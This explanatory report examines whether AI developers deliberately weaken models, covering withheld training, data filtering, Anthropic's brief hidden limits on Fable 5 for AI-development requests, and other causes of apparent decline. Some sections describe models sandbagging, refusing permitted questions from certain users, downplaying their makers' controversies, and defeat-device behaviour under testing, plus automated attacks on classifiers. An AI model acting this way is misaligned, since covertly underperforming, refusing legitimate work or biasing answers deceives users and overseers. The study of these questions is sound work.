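Anthropic withheld cyber training from both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so P should be near zero in each, and the improvement between them has to come from something else. In two months, complete Firefox exploits rose from 22 to 131, and the share of partial successes that became complete exploits rose from 13% to 60%. Changes to the tests don't seem to explain the improvement. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in building an attack on Chrome's JavaScript engine, Anthropic reported almost the same score for Opus 4.8 in May (5.45) and July (5.56).

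Anthropic attributes the rise to the model becoming more generally capable, which is the most likely explanation. Some of the gain may have come from programming exercises that overlap with security work, such as finding bugs, which a developer can hardly leave out of a coding model's training. Either way, the model became several times better at something its developer had chosen not to teach it. Its exploit writing, which had lagged, also improved enormously.

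Withholding training in a field may delay an ability without preventing it, and the delay may be short. At the start of September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests, including OSS-Fuzz and the Firefox test. Three weeks later, it reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in Opus 5.5's system card. The card's summary of those results doesn't mention whether Anthropic again avoided cyber training. If Anthropic did, general progress closed the gap within two months of Opus 5's release; otherwise, Anthropic had dropped the restriction by then.

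Anthropic now relies more heavily on safeguards in the software around its models. These safeguards had always affected ordinary users more than any weakening during training. In Anthropic's May tests, Opus 4.8 solved 78.8% of CyberGym tasks with its safeguards off and 1.0% with them on. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 is the first Opus model to launch with cybersecurity and biology safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1.

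### Hazardous material left out of the training data

Some developers have also disclosed that they filtered their training data. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining data, reusing filters from GPT-4o.

Filtering makes particular sense for a model like this, which people can run on their own computers. OpenAI can't use a classifier to screen their exchanges with it, and users can train away its refusals. But OpenAI took the filters from GPT-4o, which it kept on its own servers, so it had not limited filtering to downloadable models.

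OpenAI didn't publish the amount of text removed or scores for an unfiltered copy in the model card, so outsiders have little basis for judging the filter's effect. The card also covers only the two gpt-oss models, so it doesn't show which of OpenAI's newer models were trained on filtered data. A biologist who gets a poor answer about a virus from gpt-oss has a documented reason to suspect a gap in its training, but can't tell whether the filter caused that failure.

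Developers of biology models have been more specific. EvolutionaryScale filtered the training data of ESM3-open, the downloadable version of its protein model ESM3, to remove viral sequences and sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It described this as a precaution for that release. The company kept the larger versions of ESM3 on its own service, and its disclosure about ESM3-open doesn't establish whether those versions were trained on the removed sequences. Evo 2's developers also stated clearly that they left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data.

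Developers of biology models can say precisely what they exclude from training, partly because databases of genomes and proteins label each entry with the organism it came from. Others can understand and roughly check a rule such as "no viruses that infect eukaryotes". Web pages don't have these labels. One article may explain how a virus spreads, how doctors treat it and how a laboratory modified it, and a chatbot developer has to decide whether to keep the whole article. A phrase such as "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" doesn't explain how the developer made thousands of these decisions.

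Anthropic's 2026 system cards are even vaguer. For both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic reports "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated copies of text. Classification sorts documents automatically, and developers commonly use it to remove spam and badly written pages, but they could also use it to remove papers on pathogens. Anthropic doesn't name any subject it removed, so the cards aren't evidence that it filtered out hazardous science, but they don't rule it out either.

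## Has a developer weakened a model without telling its users?

Anthropic says that for about two days in June 2026, it had a hidden limit on Fable 5. When someone asked the model for help building a frontier language model (one of the most advanced), Anthropic's systems could make the answer worse without telling them. The limit affected only some requests, whereas filtering and withheld training change a model for everyone who uses it. Anthropic had published the policy in the model's system card on 9 June, and by 11 June it had apologised and replaced the hidden limit with a visible one.

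### What Anthropic disclosed on 9 June

The policy took up part of section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. Anthropic has since rewritten that section, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the release, reproduces the original. Anthropic wrote that it had limited Claude's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as requests to build pretraining pipelines, build the infrastructure that spreads training across many machines, or design chips for machine learning.

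In biology, cybersecurity and distillation, Fable 5 openly passed flagged requests to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic wrote that the new safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic would let Fable 5 respond but weaken its answers with methods such as changed prompts, steering, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of values instead of all the model's weights. Anthropic expected little effect on the model's behaviour beyond the intended one. The passage did not specify which of these methods Anthropic used or give a measurement of how much worse the answers would be.

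Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have had a much larger share of their own traffic affected. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, and all the affected requests came from 0.1% of them, the limits would have affected 30% of those organisations' requests. Companies that build language models probably send far more traffic than average. If they sent ten times the average, the share would be about 3%.

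Anthropic didn't mention the policy in its launch post. It listed the areas its classifiers covered as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promised to tell users whenever a request fell back to Opus. The promise held for those areas. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls the omission misleading, with good reason, since most readers would have assumed the list was complete.

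### What was secret

Some press reports were wrong about what Anthropic had hidden. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that the model's documentation omitted the restriction and that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also described a silent switch to a less capable model. But the original section 1.5 disclosed the restriction and stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model.

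Anthropic hid from users which answers the limit affected. An engineer who had read section 1.5 would have known that Anthropic might weaken answers about training infrastructure, but not whether it had weakened a particular one. Someone who had read only the launch post would have had no reason to suspect that Anthropic was weakening any answers.

The disclosure still matters, because Anthropic could have kept the policy secret and outsiders would have had little chance of finding it. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) believed this was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind.

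Nobody appears to have publicly identified a user whose work the hidden limits affected, or measured a drop in quality. Engadget wrote that researchers had "found" the rerouting but gave no example. According to thezvi, many people on Twitter confidently claimed that the true rate must have been much higher than 0.03%, but users couldn't count the hidden interventions.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the limits did no harm. They applied to a small share of requests for about two days, and Anthropic designed them to go unnoticed. Outsiders had very little time to compare the hidden version with its replacement. According to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, which archives the system card, access to both models stopped on 12 June under a US government export-control directive. Anthropic could presumably check which requests it had altered, but the revised system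 card gives no count.

### The backlash and the reversal

Criticism spread on social media within hours of the release. It came from both open-source researchers who already disliked Anthropic's closed approach and AI safety experts who usually side with the company (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that researchers using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would find the model "becoming a bit dumb" when they reached the AI part of their work.

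On 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. A spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." In a longer statement from its developer account, Anthropic said it had chosen invisible safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release them sooner. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reprints the statement.

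On the day of the release, Lambert asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic didn't use a classifier to downgrade AI research requests, as it did in the other restricted fields. Two days later he added a note crediting Anthropic for making that change quickly, though he thought it did not fully restore trust.

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The two versions of the safeguard differ as follows.

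| | Version of 9 June | Version of 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers a flagged request | Fable 5, with its effectiveness limited | Opus 4.8 in the apps; by default, nobody in the API |
| What the user is told | Nothing | A notice in the apps, or a refusal with a reason in the API |
| Published estimate of reach | About 0.03% of traffic and under 0.1% of organisations | No figure |
| False positives | "Very few", according to Anthropic | More, until Anthropic improves the classifier |

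The new section 1.5 says the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. The old section made a similar promise only about coding work. The new promise is broader, but it is harder to check because it gives no figure.

The revised section also leaves out the list of techniques. According to the changelog, Anthropic replaced an earlier version. A later section on the model's welfare describes that version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", meaning changes made while the model was running. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures, and Anthropic tracked signs of apparent distress in the model before launch. Readers have to rely on critics' copies for the original wording and the 0.03% estimate.

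thezvi gave Anthropic an A+ for reversing within 48 hours without first defending the mistake in public, and a B− for its explanation. The apology was for the secrecy. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, and by its own account the new classifier would flag more people by mistake.

### Slowing careless rivals or protecting a lead

Anthropic defended the restriction mainly by arguing that Fable 5 could speed up rival developers who might lack comparable safeguards, though it admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. The argument works only if Fable 5 is good enough at AI development for its help to matter, and if restricting that help slows rivals down.

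The system card contains evidence on both sides of the first condition. After its researchers had used Mythos 5 extensively, Anthropic concluded that the model did not seem close to being able to replace them, especially the senior ones. The company also saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. thezvi noticed a tension, since Anthropic judged the model to be well below its danger threshold for automating AI research but restricted other people from using it for much the same work.

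The two positions are compatible if the model can save skilled engineers a lot of time without replacing them. In one of Anthropic's tests, models try to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 achieved an average speedup of about 70 times, and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. Anthropic equates a speedup of more than four times with four to eight hours of human work. A rival limited to Opus would therefore be at some disadvantage on tasks like this one, which has a clear numerical goal. Part of the gap arose because Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further improvements. The test provides little evidence about whether either model can choose a promising research direction.

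Critics thought the restriction mainly protected Anthropic's business. Lambert called it market entrenchment presented as safety. Ball wrote that the secrecy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". His objection carries some weight because he accepted the other safeguards as crude but basically necessary, thezvi reports. According to the same report, he also thought Anthropic had done the right thing once it understood the reaction.

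Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, attacked the safety argument. He said Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, so the frontier would still advance and Anthropic's lead would grow. If the aim was to slow AI that improves AI, he argued, the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier work and let everyone else have it. The frontier would then, "by definition", not advance.

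That would hold only until a rival caught up. The new leader would then have to stop too, and so would every leader after it, which would require an industry-wide agreement. Still, Howard identified a real weakness in Anthropic's case. Restricting outsiders can reduce the danger from careless competitors, but it does nothing about the danger from Anthropic's own acceleration. People who think Anthropic is much more careful than its rivals will probably accept that, but those who doubt it will think the company is restraining everyone except itself.

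thezvi considered a commercial motive legitimate too. On this view, Anthropic may protect an expensive product from competitors whether or not it also fears them, and the real mistake was hiding the limit. Willison disagreed, writing after the reversal that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether. Making the limit visible doesn't settle that disagreement, because a visible restriction protects Anthropic's lead just as well.

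After the backlash, Anthropic also cited national security. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies had an edge in advanced chips and the software that gets the most out of them. The spokesperson said the safeguards were meant to keep Claude from eroding that edge, for example by optimising foreign adversaries' chips. thezvi reports that Anthropic described those adversaries as the primary target. This rationale fits chip design better than the rest of the policy. The safeguards select requests by subject, so an American university working on training infrastructure could trigger them just as a foreign laboratory could.

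### Narrow and hidden, or wide and visible

Anthropic had a serious technical reason for secrecy. When a safeguard is visible, anyone trying to get past it learns at once whether an attempt has failed. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* notes that many automated attacks depend on this feedback, including one that the UK AI Security Institute had used against Anthropic's classifiers. When a hidden safeguard makes an answer slightly worse, the failure is much harder to recognise. A visible classifier therefore needs a wider safety margin than a hidden one, so it catches more innocent people.

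So Anthropic was choosing between two kinds of harm to legitimate users. The hidden version would affect fewer of them, but they wouldn't know their answers had been weakened. More would lose access to Fable 5 for a request under the visible version, but they could see what had happened and use another tool.

Even if the visible classifier wrongly flagged ten times as many people as the hidden one, it would do less total harm if each hidden mistake were more than ten times as harmful. This seems quite likely for engineering work. With a visible fallback, someone may lose a few minutes and get a somewhat weaker answer. With a hidden one, an engineer could spend days on a poor design, or abandon a good idea because the model had implemented it badly. The engineer would also have paid Fable's price for the weakened answer, which Engadget reported was a worry among researchers.

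thezvi also preferred a visible limit, even if it triggered in ten times as many cases across ten times as many organisations. But nobody outside Anthropic knows the real ratio. The company published no false positive rate for either version, so its claim that the hidden one made very few mistakes remains untested.

Secrecy would also have made mistakes harder to correct. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits years of user complaints with making Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise. People can't report a false positive they never see. They also can't tell if a hidden safeguard gradually spreads to more subjects, because they might blame the worse answers on a general decline in the model. With the visible version, Anthropic asked users to report mistakes through its apps or an appeal form. In biology, where users could see the blocks and complained loudly, it narrowed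 its classifier within two months, although outsiders can't tell how much the complaints contributed.

A footnote in the same essay raises the question of why, if hidden limits resist attack better, as Anthropic's technical argument holds, Anthropic did not use them in biology and cybersecurity, where misuse seems more dangerous. One possible answer is that hidden errors would be more dangerous there too. A hospital's security team might ask the model to look for flaws in its software, receive a deliberately weak report and conclude that the software was safe. But an AI development team might also rely on a deliberately weakened answer about why a training run is failing. In its statements, Anthropic gives speed and precision as the reasons for its choice but doesn't address why it treated the fields differently.

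### Research near the boundary

Anthropic wanted a technical barrier as well as its written ban on developing competing models, because the ban alone wouldn't stop the companies most willing to break it. This is a reasonable argument for some kind of enforcement.

But the terms of service cover far more than the development Anthropic said it was worried about. The consumer version bans using Claude to develop competing products or services, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that, read literally, this could cover any AI research. For example, a student who uses Claude to train a small model that sorts bird photographs might technically break the terms, though Anthropic presumably wasn't worried about competition from students.

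The system card described a narrower target, but it was hard to tell where it ended. Researchers who work on making language models safe often train them, alter their training data or examine their internal workings, and these tasks can look much like ordinary model development. The essay's author asked many friends in safety research whether their projects would trigger the hidden limits. Almost none could tell, and they were very hesitant to use Fable 5. If the model would have made their work faster, the policy was slowing safety research even when it didn't alter any answers.

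This evidence comes from one person's friends on the first day of an angry public argument, so we can't tell from it how many researchers stayed away. But the friends' uncertainty was reasonable, because Anthropic had given three examples of restricted work and no rule for deciding borderline cases.

Academics and open-source developers had a broader complaint. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, Will Brown of the open-source startup Prime Intellect thought Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Lambert argued that people outside the largest companies help keep AI safe by understanding it and helping others understand it. Losing access to the strongest model would affect them more than it would affect a rich competitor, which could use its own model.

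With visible fallback, these researchers can now tell when Opus is helping them, but they still don't get Fable 5. In a comment on the essay, one user described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This was probably a false positive, since the task sounds far from building a frontier model. The user found the answer so good that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice. This is only one anecdote, and the fallback was disclosed, but it illustrates how easily someone reading a single answer could miss a drop in capability.

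### The effect on everyone else's trust

Hidden limits can also make people distrust answers that the limits never affected. thezvi thought this was the decisive objection. Whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd, someone would suspect sabotage. Even if the limits triggered on only 0.03% of requests, people might worry about 3% of requests, or people in half of all organisations might worry about their work. These figures are illustrative, but this wider worry explains why Anthropic's small estimate reassured so few people.

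The overall average was also the wrong number for anyone working in the field. Let f be the share of a person's requests that the hidden limit affects, and b the share of answers that are bad for ordinary reasons. If every affected answer is bad, the chance that a particular bad answer was weakened deliberately is:

f / (f + (1 − f) × b)

Suppose an unrestricted model gives a bad answer 10% of the time and a restricted one always does. If the limit affects 0.03% of a user's requests, which is the overall average, the chance that it caused a given bad answer is about 0.3%, so suspicion would nearly always be mistaken. At an organisation where the limit affects 3% of requests, the chance is 24%, and at 30% it is 81%. A researcher near the boundary doesn't know which figure applies and can't work it out from Anthropic's published average. An outside evaluator who gets an unexpectedly low score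 faces the same uncertainty.

Several critics compared the policy with a danger that Anthropic itself studies. Safety researchers worry about models that appear to help while secretly holding back, and the system card discusses the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI companies. To a user at one of those companies, Fable 5 with the hidden limits on would have looked much like a model doing this, although Anthropic had made the decision to hold back. Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying the user "categorically misaligned". Misalignment usually refers to a model's own goals, so this stretches the term, but the practical problem for the user is similar.

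The policy also conflicted with Anthropic's published principles for its models. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* points to a line in Claude's constitution, which sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. According to that line, Claude should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging its response". Anthropic had trained the model towards this standard, but the system it built around the model did the opposite.

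Forethought, a research organisation, is more worried about other uses of the same machinery. A company could make a model less honest about one sensitive subject, or biased in favour of one government, and only for certain users. Such a change would be quick to introduce and withdraw, and far easier to hide than a change to the model's training. Governments might press AI companies to make such changes, as they have pressed social media companies over what people post. Forethought doesn't claim that any company has done this. It wants companies to promise not to intervene in this way without disclosing it, to make their disclosures prominent, and to hold the whole service to the standards they publish for the model.

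thezvi argued that some of the outrage ignored common practice. Every AI company already suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, for example to keep its models from producing sexual or violent material. The comparison is fair up to a point, since users rarely learn everything that training has discouraged. But a model trained to avoid violent scenes will tend to avoid them for everyone. A limit that switches on for selected requests can make the same model excellent for one customer and mediocre for another, and the second customer will have heard from the first how good it is.

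### Later models and other developers

Anthropic's documentation for programmers has a refusal category for AI development, but it is unclear how later versions of Fable treat such requests. In the 5.1 system card, Anthropic describes Fable's extra safeguards as covering high-risk fields "such as biology and cybersecurity", without giving a full list. For Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic has named the fallback models for those two fields. Neither statement shows how widely Fable 5.2 restricts AI development, or whether the classifier has become more precise since June. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has brought the hidden version back, but a user couldn't rule it out by looking at an answer.

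Other developers may forbid the same work without technically limiting it. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a ban on using a model to build competing AI systems is standard across the industry. Such a contract clause lets a company close an account or sue, but it doesn't make the model's answers worse. Anthropic's remark is therefore no evidence that OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI weaken help with AI development, openly or secretly. Anthropic's hidden limits became known only because the company described them in its own system card, so another developer's silence doesn't show whether it has similar limits.

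## What else can make a model look deliberately weakened?

Unless a developer admits weakening a model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, people who suspect it have only the model's bad answers as evidence. Some of these suspicions have led to careful tests or company investigations. The problems people noticed were usually real, but in most cases something other than deliberate weakening could explain them.

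### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

By mid-2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had got worse since its release in March. A popular rumour was that OpenAI had degraded it to save money on computing, which OpenAI denied. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then compared the March and June versions, both of which OpenAI still offered through its API. The March version correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10%.

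In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found problems with both results. Every number in the prime-number test was prime, so a model could get full marks by always answering "prime". When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking for divisors. In the programming test, the June version had started adding marks that format code for display, which the automatic checker rejected.

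Chen and colleagues revised their study on 1 August in response, according to a reply to a reader on AI as Normal Technology. With 500 composite numbers added, accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. That drop doesn't show that the March version could identify primes, because a model that called a number composite only if it was even or ended in 5 would also score about 84%. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in the range they used, 1,000 to 20,000, meet that condition. The March version's sample answers fit this explanation: it got 16450 and 9175 right but stated that 4323 isn't divisible by 3. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, which would explain why they saw no real difference in ability.

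The June version had still become less useful in some ways. When Chen and colleagues asked it to reason step by step about primes, it replied without doing so, in an average of 3.9 characters, compared with 638.3 in March. Software that relied on the old behaviour could break. But GPT-4's programming seemed to have collapsed only when its answers were scored with the formatting marks left in. Once the marks were removed from the same answers, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version 52%.

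A small overall decline can also hide larger changes. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. These figures imply that about 4 to 8 questions in every 100 went from right to wrong, while up to 4 went from wrong to right. A doctor who happened to ask about those it now got wrong would have had good reason to think the model had got worse.

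Zaharia confirmed that the team wasn't alleging intentional degradation. The study doesn't disprove the rumour either, since it tested only a few tasks and examined outputs, not OpenAI's decisions. Willison (2023) thought users were probably noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off. He also complained that OpenAI changed the model without release notes, leaving users to guess what was different.

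### Claude's quality problems in 2025 and 2026

Users began complaining about Claude in August 2025. Some suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power when demand was high, and one commenter on Hacker News noticed a drop in quality around noon Eastern time. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed three bugs.

Three infrastructure bugs made Anthropic's Claude models perform worse. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's main models at the time, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The second corrupted some output on servers running Google's chips. The third was a fault in the software that translates the model's calculations for those chips, and it affected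 the small model Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes the symptoms as odd characters, broken code and a tendency to select worse responses.

Individual users could easily have mistaken these bugs for targeted weakening. If each request in the worst hour had a 16% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent ten would have had about an 83% chance of having at least one misrouted, while someone who sent one would probably have noticed nothing. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the first bug from 5 August, though its effects grew at the end of the month. Outsiders can't verify the account in full, but it explains the symptoms better than a secret policy would, since a company trying to save money would be unlikely to insert odd characters into its answers.

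The second episode centred on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In April 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported complaints about Claude's performance. Anthropic later traced them to three changes in its products, which it described in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*:

| Change | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but somewhat weaker answers |
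| Bug in clearing old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive work in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| New length limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one of Anthropic's tests |

Only the second change was purely a bug. Anthropic chose the lower effort setting because high effort sometimes made the program appear frozen, even though its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence. It announced the change inside the product and let users turn the setting back up. The change was deliberate and lowered default performance, but it applied to every subject, so it wasn't a capability restriction. The length limits were also deliberate, although weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

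Changes that apply to everyone can still hurt work in some fields more than others. A chemist who started a two-hour simulation and then returned to the conversation could trigger the reasoning bug, while a student asking quick history questions would not. Lowering the model's effort would probably also matter more for a long derivation than for a definition. The chemist, or a researcher working on the derivation, might conclude that Anthropic had weakened the model in their subject.

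Anthropic wrote in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models. Less than two months later, it released Fable 5 with hidden limits on help with AI development. The denial may have been true at the time, and Anthropic's explanation of the Claude Code problems is specific and plausible, but users now have good reason to want more than a general denial. In September 2026, The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) found people on Hacker News complaining again that models had quietly got worse, and that nobody could prove it.

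### DeepSeek's less secure code

The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes the experiment.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a bank in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs. They sent every combination to the model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. Another language model graded the code for security flaws and was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 that a person had also graded. The researchers ran the downloadable model directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's website could have affected the results.

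DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The location was irrelevant to the programming task, so it should not have affected the rate.

The Tibet result isn't very strong by itself. R1 wrote 250 programs for each description, and if the programs were independent, chance alone would create a gap this large about 3% of the time. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, three or four such gaps would be unsurprising. The wider pattern is more convincing. CrowdStrike found significant increases for several sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and it found similar results in a smaller model derived from R1.

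The model also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost never refused. Its written reasoning sometimes contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a short refusal. So it was often able to do the work and had learned to decline it.

CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. That training could have taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and the association could then have affected its code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on something narrow makes a model behave badly in areas the training didn't cover. CrowdStrike offered this only as a possible explanation and didn't test it.

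The refusals and the insecure code therefore probably need different explanations. The developer could easily have trained the model to refuse for political reasons and, in doing so, accidentally caused it to write insecure code. An increase of only eight percentage points is also hard to reconcile with a plan to sabotage particular customers, since most of the programs for the Tibetan customer had no serious flaw.

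A hidden trigger doesn't prove intent. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares some AI behaviour to the software that Volkswagen used to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. Its definition covers systems that detect a test, change their behaviour without disclosing the trigger, and do better by the test's stated standard as a result. The definition excludes open refusals and ordinary weakness on unfamiliar material, but it includes behaviour that training produced without anyone planning it. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't clearly fit, because the word "Tibet" doesn't indicate a test.

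### Worse answers for some people

A model can also give worse answers depending on who seems to be asking. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, all multiple-choice. They placed a short biography of an imaginary user before each question and varied the user's education, level of English and country of origin.

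All three models did worse on the misconception questions when the user had less education or wasn't a native English speaker. The science results were less consistent. Claude was significantly less accurate for less educated users, while GPT-4's small decline could have been due to chance. Llama 3's only notable drop was for users who had less education and weren't native speakers, and the evidence for it was statistically weak.

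Part of Claude's lower accuracy came from refusals, which the researchers counted as incorrect answers. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. For less educated users from Iran or Russia, it refused questions on subjects including nuclear power, anatomy and weapons. An Iranian student could have concluded that Anthropic had restricted Claude's answers on nuclear science, even though an American student asking the same question would have received an answer.

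Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggested that the models had picked up prejudices from their training data. The people who rate answers during training may also reward ones that match their own mistaken beliefs. Either could happen without anyone deciding to give some users worse science answers, but the researchers tested neither explanation. They also acknowledged that people rarely introduce themselves with a biography, and that the study's AI-written biographies could exaggerate stereotypes. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may be very different now.

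A more recent study, *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Some models downplayed their own makers' controversies, but the study found no evidence of this in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. Ordinary users wouldn't notice the bias, which appeared only in statistical comparisons of many answers. The companies have an obvious motive to create this selective weakness, but the study doesn't establish whether any of them did so on purpose.

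### Suspicions about particular sciences

Virologists have the best reason to suspect a restriction, since developers have announced limits on their subject. Those announcements make deliberate weakening plausible, but they don't show that the limits caused a particular bad answer.

In chemistry, some evidence suggests that developers have not removed dangerous knowledge altogether. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) tested models on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and many scored high. Darwin1.5-7B and FORGE scored lowest, but a low score isn't evidence that someone removed the knowledge, because the model may simply not be very capable. A model can also score high and still refuse to help with an experiment, so high scores don't rule out other restrictions.

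In nuclear science, the published evidence points more to ordinary weakness than to deliberate weakening. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a workshop where researchers tried AI models on nuclear energy problems. The models were good at summarising literature and planning early research, but struggled with new materials, advanced simulation code and specialised details. The report recommends collecting more nuclear-specific data, and ORNL, the US national laboratory that hosted the workshop, also proposed models specialised in the field. A lack of nuclear training data would explain this pattern well, especially since the models did best where they could rely on published text. But the workshop had no unrestricted versions of the models for comparison, so it couldn't rule out a restriction.

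Some claims cover science as a whole. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) suggests that companies' voluntary safety restrictions may be slowing AI's progress in scientific discovery. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure the restrictions' effect, and it also lists more basic problems, such as poor long-term planning.

Behnam Neyshabur's complaint about cancer and Alzheimer's research is also weaker evidence than it might sound. He was reacting to Anthropic's limits on AI development, and the posts Goldman quotes don't describe a medical experiment that failed because of those limits. He had expected such restrictions for eight months, and the policy partly proved him right, but it didn't show that Anthropic had weakened Fable 5's knowledge of either disease.

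### Ordinary causes to rule out

Before blaming a developer, an observer should consider at least six other explanations.

| Cause | How it can look like a restriction | A simple first check |
|---|---|---|
| Thin training data | The model knows the basics but gets specialised details wrong | Try an equally obscure subject that nobody would consider dangerous |
| Refusals scored as errors | Scores are low in sensitive fields | Count refusals and wrong answers separately |
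| Serving faults | Quality drops suddenly for some users | Repeat the questions later and check the company's incident log |
| Cheaper settings | Hard, multi-step problems suffer most | Record the effort setting and raise it |
| Changed system prompt | Answers become shorter or use a different format | Ask the same questions through the API |
| Chance | One field scores badly in one test | Repeat the test with new questions |

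Refusals can greatly distort a comparison. Suppose a model answers 90% of physics questions correctly and would do equally well in virology, but refuses a fifth of the virology questions. If the tester counts refusals as errors, the model's virology score falls to 72%. If the tester leaves them out, the score stays at 90% and the results don't show the restriction. It's better to publish both scores, along with the number of refusals.

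An observer should also check that both scores come from the same model. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick to a popular leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Ferrara recounts that Meta released a different version to the public. Someone who compared the public model with the leaderboard result could have concluded that Meta had weakened it after the test.

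Testing more subjects makes false alarms more likely. If a researcher compares two equally good versions of a model in 20 independent fields and flags any result with a 5% probability of occurring by chance, there is about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The researcher can retest the flagged field with new questions. If the first result was due to chance, the second test has only a 5% chance of flagging the field again. But a model that learned too little nuclear physics will probably do badly on both tests, even if nobody tried to restrict it.

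## Can one field be removed without damaging the fields around it?

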